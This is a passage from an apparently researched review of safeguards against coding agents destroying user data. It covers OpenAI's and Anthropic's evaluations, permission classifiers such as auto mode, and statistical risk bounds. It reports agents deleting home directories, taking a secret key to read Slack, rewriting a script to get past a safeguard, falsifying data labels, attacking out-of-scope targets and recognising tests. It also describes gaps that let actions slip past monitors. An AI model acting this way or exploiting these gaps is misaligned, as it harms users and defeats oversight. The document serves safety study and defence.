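| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

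Scores in the first column rise for most of the series, but training may not be the only cause. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI dropped its extra cautionary prompts for GPT-5.6, and the score fell. In *GPT-5.6*, the AI blogger thezvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards", but welcomed the move from prompts to training. The fall is slightly smaller than it appears in the table, because OpenAI's later measurement put GPT-5.5 at 0.88.

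An agent that does nothing never overwrites anyone's work, so OpenAI also counts how often a model both leaves the user's data intact and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did this 44% of the time, even though Sol had a lower avoidance score. Perhaps Sol kept going in some hard cases where GPT-5.5 failed harmlessly, which would fit the persistence that OpenAI describes. The cheaper models, Terra and Luna, did worse on both measures. Luna avoided overwriting data 73% of the time, and both avoided it and completed the task correctly 32% of the time.

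GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the ordinary test but worse on the harder one, where it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases, down from 18%. Results improved greatly after OpenAI also trained its agents on this kind of cleanup, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these deliberately difficult cases.

This pattern is consistent with a model that improves more in the situations it was trained on than in similar ones, such as those involving the path mistakes behind the July deletions. Rewarding an agent in training for respecting edits could also make it more careful about paths, but these scores do not show whether it has.

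*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary by outsiders, reports that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview attempted destructive behavior in 0.3% of cases in Anthropic's test of destructive actions in production. If a million real cases were like the test cases, that would mean 3,000 attempts. In tests with Claude Code, the model was less destructive than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The commentary also points out that falling rates can mislead, because the remaining failures can do more damage as models become more capable and people give them more authority. If failures become half as common but each does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as large.

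### The deployment simulation

The tests so far use situations that someone designed to provoke a failure. To learn what happens in ordinary work, OpenAI simulates a deployment with past tasks from its own employees. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 Codex tasks and proceeded as follows:

1. It kept the conversation up to the final turn exactly as it had been.
2. It had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, using the same harness as the real product.
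3. When a model called a tool, another language model produced the response. It could run code in a reconstruction of the employee's workspace to make the response accurate.
4. An automatic monitor rated any misaligned behavior in the new turn from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4, the level for misaligned plans. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would put each model's severity-4 rate below about 55 in a million.

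At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags at severity 3 or higher, compared with about 1,350 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's count of 34 is small, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 430 to 880, but the difference between the models is much too large to be due to chance. OpenAI repeated the comparison with another new model, GPT-6 Sol, on 50,319 tasks. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, which is almost the same rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as in the first comparison.

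These figures cover only the final turn of each task. If a session had ten turns, each with the same independent risk, Astra's chance of at least one severe flag would be about 0.6%. Most of the flags may have nothing to do with lost data. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get past a safeguard. Flags for credential searches were more common than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the total fell.

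OpenAI warns, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, that such results do not directly measure safety outside the company. It had also described Sol's rates of misaligned behavior as low in absolute terms, and the first reports of deleted home directories came a day later. OpenAI's employees may rarely run an agent with full access on a personal laptop without backups. If so, their old tasks would contain little evidence about what happens when someone does.

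Even inside the company, the simulation also cannot show what happens when Astra makes a small mistake early on and builds on it for hours. It fixes everything before the final turn, so it only shows how Astra continues earlier work, which was often another model's.

### Evaluation awareness

A low failure rate is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave better because it expects to be graded, or more carelessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. OpenAI searched each model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, for signs that the model suspected a test. In the simulation, these signs appeared in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories (records of the agent's steps) and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

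Astra probably voiced this suspicion too rarely for it to explain the better result. Even if Astra behaved perfectly whenever it voiced suspicion, and would otherwise have failed at its usual rate in those tasks, its true failure rate would be 34 in about 49,000, or 0.069%, still about half of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

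Unspoken suspicion is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra can control the content of its chain of thought better than Sol and less often writes down incriminating information. The monitor also relies on the chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect. This matters less for the most obvious disasters, because in OpenAI's tests a monitor could often recognize a highly destructive action from the action alone.

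OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by giving GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of trajectories, one real and one simulated with Astra, and having it pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5.6 Sol found the two hard to distinguish. Astra might detect differences that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, missed.

Comparing simulations with later real use provides better evidence. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used simulation to predict that it would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company later showed an increase of similar size. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the company compared simulated and actual rates of various kinds of misaligned behavior in GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. The method therefore seems quite good at predicting changes between models when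 the work stays similar.

Tests by outside groups provide weaker reassurance. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing. The same caution seems right for rates of destructive actions measured in scenarios that the model often recognizes as artificial.

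### The format of the test

Results can also change when the situation stays the same and only the form of the answer differs. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. They wrote 94 fictional scenarios in which the model had to either take a harmful action or lose a goal it had been given. They then varied how it could respond:

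- When it had to choose between two labels, it gave the harmful option an average probability of 37.5%.
- When it described its next action in a sentence, it chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses.
- When it had to issue a tool call, it chose the harmful action in 73.8% of responses.

A model that refuses most of the time on a multiple-choice test can therefore cause harm most of the time when it acts through tools. Yet it usually follows a decision already in the transcript. In a separate experiment with shorter prompts, the researchers inserted either a refusal or a harmful choice into the transcript and then had the model act. It took the harmful action about 3% of the time after a refusal and about 98% of the time after a harmful choice. The tool format seems to change the decision itself when the model hasn't already committed to one.

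The researchers also placed the conflicts in a simulated mailbox. When the relevant messages were open and the prompt stated that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took it in 45.3% of runs. When the model had to find the messages and work this out for itself, the rate fell to 2.8%. This low rate is weak evidence of safety, because in 84% of the runs in this second setup the model neither took the harmful action nor refused. A more capable model might find the messages and reach the decision more often, so a low rate that comes from incompetence could rise as models improve.

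These percentages come from one model, much weaker than current agents, and may not carry over to them. But small changes in a test can matter for new models too. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate is about 30 times the second, so either result alone would be a poor estimate of the other.

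Measuring real use avoids much of this problem. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools. This could eventually show how often the agent fails in the settings its users choose, although it would count only failures that the monitor recognizes. Some irreversible actions would also be discovered only after they had harmed users.

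## Second position: check each action before it runs

The second position is that something other than the agent should judge each risky action before the harness carries it out. A bad tool call then does harm only if the judge also gets it wrong. If an agent proposes a dangerous action in one session in 1,000 and the judge misses 17% of such actions, about one session in 5,900 ends in harm.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate model to check actions. Training pushes the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a request for permission as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately.

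Two kinds of judge are in use: a person who answers permission prompts, and an action classifier.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

One great advantage of having the user judge each action is that they know what they meant by the request. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance.

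The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%).

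Reading the prompt may not help much either, because it shows the command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in that script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes the problem to automatic approval in 80 cases and to prompts that gave too little information in 31.

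Many tools let users click "don't ask again", so a user who is briefly impatient can grant a lasting permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be tired of the prompts.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with a classifier for most risky actions. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, a tool call goes through these steps:

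1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
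3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same input again, reasons about it step by step, and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying. Some agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, occasionally try to get around a block.

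The second step leaves a gap because the classifier never reviews edits inside the project. In a stress test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. When the command-line tool an agent expected was missing, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the files that stored the system's state.

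The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, leaving both in made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

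Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent found a job ID in a query or made it up. For example, the agent might cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that job.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also blocks `rm -rf` on a shell variable by default if nothing in the conversation it receives sets that variable. This rule might not have stopped the July deletions, because the agent had tried to set `$HOME` itself, and the new value could have appeared from the transcript to still apply. Under a separate fixed rule, Claude Code never automatically approves a command that it recognizes as deleting the whole home directory, such as `rm -rf ~`, unless the user has both turned off permission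 checks and disabled this protection.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together. The harmless calls came from its employees' normal work, while the attempts to leak data were synthetic.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions let through (of 52) | Data leaks let through (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
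| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column gives false-positive rates and the other two give false-negative rates. The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

Anthropic might accept this because people would probably soon switch off a check that interrupted them too often. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million calls, the filter alone would miss about 7 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 85,000 harmless ones. Both stages together would miss 17 dangerous calls and block about 4,000 harmless ones. Even then, about 98% of blocks would be false alarms.

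With only 52 overeager actions, the 95% interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The published rates may be averages over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, which is not a whole number of actions. Repeated runs on the same 52 actions do little to narrow the uncertainty about new ones. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

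In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

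OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, it reviewed 720 and refused 7. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones.

Error rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode allowed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized and blocked 19 of 52 that did not. An attacker could also raise the miss rate by searching for harmful actions that the classifier allows.

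### Effects that the command does not show

A classifier that reads only the conversation, like a person reading a prompt, may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how a file in each project defines "clean".

The Caper system runs each command before it is approved. It saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in an isolated container and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves and otherwise restores the snapshot.

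The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode's own classifier procedure, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place, 6.9% did, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the judge, so 62.7% isn't the failure rate of Anthropic's product. But both conditions used the same models, so the improvement comes from the new procedure.

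A trial run works only for effects that can be rolled back. Caper cuts off the network during the trial and reports any attempted connections. For an email or a payment, the judge still has to decide without seeing the result.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and published a direct comparison with human review to support the decision. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

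The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%), and let through only six that the testers had blocked. As Willison points out, auto mode would not have prevented the other 11%.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

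The setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people paid to finish a coding task have little reason to stop and investigate a prompt. The company that ran the comparison also sells the classifier. It does not say how many different commands the testers saw, and if there were only a few, the 89% reflects a few judgments repeated many times. It also does not give the classifier's false-positive rate in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

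People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Participants who approved actions one at a time refused about 60% of those that overreached, letting through 96 of 238. Seven of the 18 actions overreached, which probably kept participants alert. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work. Still, the gap between 14% and 60% suggests that there is no single human error rate to compare a classifier with.

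Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

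This comparison involves real stakes, but nobody assigned the sessions to the two modes at random. People may have kept manual approval for their most delicate systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged mild sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's share would be lower even if it prevented nothing.

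### What the position concedes

Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier will enforce a user's instruction such as "don't push", but may lose it if compaction removes the message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees either.

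Human review is still worth recommending, despite a study in which people caught 14% of dangerous commands, because someone who checks two production changes a week can take the time to find out what a command would do, unlike someone answering a fiftieth prompt in one session. Some evidence also links having something concrete to check with more careful review. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

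## Third position: bound the risk statistically

Anthropic and OpenAI publish error rates for their classifiers, but neither commits to an upper limit on those rates in real use. People who hold the third position want such a limit, with a stated confidence level. In their view, a test average guarantees nothing by itself, because another sample could have given a different average.

They also argue that one can obtain the limit without understanding the model. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, need only a set of test cases and a rule for deciding which outputs were harmful. The calculation is the same whatever the reason for a failure and whether the model's weights are public or secret. How the test cases relate to future ones does matter, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume about this.

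### Concentration bounds

Suppose that a developer runs n independent sessions, drawn at random from the kind of work the agent will do, and that a share r of them end in a violation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate p satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the developer needs n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million sessions. Zhang and Kang write ln(2/δ), which also allows for errors in the other direction and raises the number to 1.8 million.

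Hoeffding's margin is the same however many failures the test records, so it must be wide enough for a failure rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Most agents fail far less often, and two other bounds are tighter when failures are rare. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the largest p that would still produce as few failures as were observed at least 5% of the time. With no failures, it reduces to the rule of three. The empirical Bernstein bound replaces the worst-case variation with the variation observed in the test. The table gives the number of sessions each bound needs for a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence.

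| Bound | If no session fails | If 1% of sessions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 12,300 | 104,000 |
| Exact binomial | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The exact bound is the best choice when each session either fails or doesn't. The other two also work for graded losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a user's files that the agent destroyed.

These bounds only measure the agent, so they don't block any of its actions, but they also can't make it safer. If an agent destroys data in 1% of sessions, more testing will only estimate that rate more precisely.

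### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control starts from the failure rate that the developer is willing to accept, called α, and adjusts a check on the agent until it meets that rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for machine learning in general. For an agent, it needs a check that gives every proposed action a risk score, as an action classifier could. The action runs if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the check blocks it or passes it to a person. The developer sets the threshold as follows:

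1. Collect n calibration cases and label those in which the action would do harm.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the average loss R, counting 1 for every harmful action that would run and 0 for every other case.
3. Choose the loosest threshold for which (n/(n+1))·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases and α = 1%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the developer can loosen the threshold as long as the check misses at most 9 harmful actions. The added 1 counts the next case as a miss before its outcome is known.

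To see why this works, suppose the next case joins the 999, and consider the loosest threshold that gives at most 10 misses among all 1,000. The developer's threshold is never looser than that, because it gives at most 9 misses among the 999 and the next case can add only one. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of being one of the 10 misses.

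Even if the check misses nothing, α can't be lower than 1/(n+1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labeled cases. With fewer, the only way to meet the limit is to block everything. The earlier figure of 3 million clean trials was higher because it was calculated for 95% confidence, which conformal risk control in this form does not provide.

The argument also assumes that a looser threshold never reduces the loss. This could fail when an agent is halfway through moving a database, because blocking the next step might do more damage than letting it finish. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true risk can then exceed α by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but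 can make the check much more cautious.

### An average, not a promise for each case

The 1% in the example is an average over both the new case and the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A developer who happens to draw an easy calibration set will choose a threshold that is too loose and keep it for every later case. With 9 misses in 999 cases, the exact binomial bound puts the miss rate below only about 1.6% at 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1%, the developer could allow at most 4 misses.

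*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter rule to tool calls. It proves that the confidence level still holds when the developer chooses the threshold from the same data, provided the cases are independent.

The average also combines different kinds of case. Rahman and colleagues divide a tool call into its fields, such as the recipient and the body of an email, and call a field violated if untrusted text has changed it against the user's wishes. In their data, "target" fields, which include recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on all fields would therefore allow up to about 8% of target fields to be violated, if every violation were in a target field. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the check let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

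They propose setting a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field. Each kind then needs its own calibration cases, and dangerous kinds can be rare. Depending on the model, there were between 0 and 22 password or credential fields to calibrate on, so the lowest possible limit for credentials alone averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%. The researchers therefore had to pool credentials with commands and targets, and their 1% guarantee covers only the pool as a whole.

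The same problem prevents a developer from making a promise about each case. To promise that "this command has at most a 1% chance of destroying your work", the developer would need many earlier cases with the same command, files and request, and almost no session has such a history. The developer can split the cases into finer groups, but each group needs at least 99 cases to support a 1% limit. For smaller groups, the developer has to assume that similar cases carry similar risks.

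A developer can also choose the wrong unit to average over. Suppose each session has 100 actions and one session in five ends with a disastrous action. The average share of harmful actions per session is 0.2%, well within a 1% limit, but 20% of sessions end in disaster. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in recorded sessions from two small models. Calibrating the check on the share of harmful steps kept that share within the limit, but in three of the four settings the paper highlights, sessions were as likely to contain harm as with no check at all (13.3% for one model and 22.5% for the other).

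Yu and colleagues calibrate on whole sessions instead. They keep a ledger of harmful events, including irreversible actions, and count a session as a loss if it contains any such event, even if the agent later repairs the damage. The steps within a session can depend on each other in any way, since only the sessions have to be exchangeable. Over 200 random splits of the recorded sessions, the average share of sessions with a harmful event stayed below the limit, although a single batch can exceed it.

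The choice of denominator can mislead in a similar way. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a check for agents that operate phones, and describes α = 0.01 as keeping harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself. Its formula actually divides by all the actions the agent proposes, so if the check lets only a tenth of them through, harmful actions could make up 10% of those that run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) targets the risk among the cases in which the system acts, which is probably closer to what a user has in mind.

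### The cost in blocked actions

A check that can't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones has to block both kinds. Yu and colleagues calculate that if a share p of the look-alike actions are harmful and the limit is α, the check must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones. With p = 10% and α = 1%, that is 90%. Any check that reads only the command has this problem with `make clean`, because the command's effect depends on the project.

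This is also a strength of the method, because a poor detector mostly leads it to block more work rather than making it less safe. Rahman and colleagues tried two detectors. The better one scored a violated field above an unviolated one 93% of the time, and the other did so 71% of the time. With a 2% limit, both kept violations of target fields at or below 0.3%. When the researchers removed the cue that the detector mainly relied on and recalibrated, the check still met its limit, but it changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

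Even with a working detector, the check greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. In the main comparison, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked sessions with no defense and in none with the calibrated check. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the check rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it restored the flagged fields to trusted values. These are estimates from recorded sessions, in which the agent could not try another approach.

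That limitation affects the guarantee as well as the cost. Yu and colleagues show that replaying recorded sessions gives the right answer if the check sends the agent nothing until it stops the session and hands it to a person or a sandbox. If the check instead sends the agent a warning and lets it continue, as Claude Code's auto mode does, the agent may do things it never did in the recordings, so the developer would have to calibrate on sessions that include the warnings.

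Feng and colleagues tested their check on a benchmark of risky phone tasks. The harm rate was 4.4% with the check, compared with 3.6% for the unprotected model AutoGLM-VLM. Unnecessary interventions rose from 1.6% to 19.2%, although they were 0.4% on a matching set of harmless tasks. The check intervened in the right cases much more often, so 80% of tasks ended correctly instead of 44%. The method picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit and so tends to use up the risk it is allowed, which helps explain why the harm rate did not fall. The test tasks also came from a different source than the calibration cases, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

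### When the work changes

Exchangeability fails when users bring new kinds of tasks, a tool changes, or the developer releases a new model. It also fails when attackers look for weak points, which a later section covers. To allow for some change, Rahman and colleagues use the standard result that the risk after a change is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If 5% of the new cases are of a kind never seen before, a 1% limit can rise to 6%.

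For rare disasters, this allowance is much larger than the original limit. A change that affects one case in 1,000 could raise a limit of one in a million to about one in 1,000. The developer also has to know the size of the change, which is hard to measure because agents' work is so varied. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating on labeled cases from the new conditions.

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the developer can reweight the old cases. Feng and colleagues describe this for phone apps. Suppose a banking app made up 1% of 1,000 calibration cases but makes up 5% of current use. Each banking case then counts five times, and every other case counts slightly less than once. This works only if the risk within each app has stayed the same. Reweighting also makes the sample less informative. Its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case, falls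 from 1,000 to about 860 in this example. If banking grew to half of all use, it would fall to about 40, because ten banking cases would carry half the weight.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine such weights with an estimate of how far the agent's runs have drifted from the calibration runs. In a simulation in which document searches and tools became less reliable partway through, only 0.3% of runs after the change both failed and got past the check, well below the target of 8%. But the system intervened in 85% of runs overall. The safety margin that their theory requires after such a change had a median of 67.5 percentage points, which, added to the 8% target, gives a nearly useless limit of about 75%. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, which seems the right way to use it.

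*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another approach for a new model. It takes data from an older system that is known to be safe and calculates how far the new model may depart from that system's behavior. The guarantee holds for a finite sample, even if a looser setting reduces the loss. The experiments covered areas such as question answering and biomolecule design, so how much the method would hinder an agent with access to files is unknown.

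### Tests that run continuously

The bounds so far assume that the developer fixed the number of cases in advance. A developer who instead checks the results every morning and stops on the first good day will get a bound that is too low. *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) describes a newer family of sequential tests whose guarantees hold no matter when the developer checks the results or why they stop.

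Suppose a developer claims that at most one session in 1,000 deletes a user's files. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim, session by session, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If it is true, the skeptic's money is an e-process, meaning that it starts at 1, can't become negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, as *CELEUS* (2026) sets out. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. So if the skeptic's money reaches $20, either the claim is false or something has happened that had at most a 5% chance.

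One such bet multiplies the money by 10 after every session with a deletion and by 0.991 after every session without one. Two deletions in the first 179 sessions are enough to raise the money to $20. If the true rate has risen to one in 100, the alarm typically sounds after a few hundred sessions. If the claim is true, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% even if monitoring continues for years.

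This is a good way to notice that a new release is worse than the last one. But the alarm in the example can't sound until two users have lost their files, so for irreversible actions it would be better to count near misses, such as deletions that a sandbox stopped.

Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply the same idea within a single run. After each step, a second model scores how likely the run is to succeed. The monitor then calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

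M = (probability of these scores in a failed run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run).

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. With α = 5%, it would stop at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they take. In practice, the developer has to estimate both probabilities from past runs, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only with high probability over the calibration data.

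The guarantee limits false alarms, which protects the user from needless interruptions, but it does not limit how many dangerous runs the monitor misses. Opoku and Banahene's alarm has the same limitation. *Conformal Selective Acting* instead starts from the hypothesis that acting at a given threshold is unsafe and tests for evidence against it. This suits irreversible actions better, but it holds actions back until enough evidence has built up.

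Sequential tests also let auditors search for failures deliberately. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a framework in which auditors can choose each test case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like. Ordinary bounds do not allow this because they require a sampling plan fixed in advance.

### Learned models of the agent's behavior

The methods in the third family build a simple probabilistic model of what the agent tends to do next and use it to predict trouble. Pro2Guard, since renamed ProbGuard, is the most developed example. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build the model as follows:

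1. An expert lists yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
2. The researchers record runs of the agent and count how often it moves from each state to each other state. They add 1 to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move they happened not to see doesn't get a probability of zero.
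3. The resulting probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state.
4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up its current state and intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below a threshold.

Step 3 solves a set of equations in which the risk of a state is the average risk of the states that can follow it. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off 40% of the time, leaves 10% of the time and otherwise stays. Once it has left, it comes back 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. If k is the risk in the kitchen and a is the risk when away, then k = 0.1a + 0.5k and a = 0.3 + 0.7k, which gives k ≈ 7% and a ≈ 35%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying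 safe would let the robot cook but would intervene as soon as it left, before anything had gone wrong.

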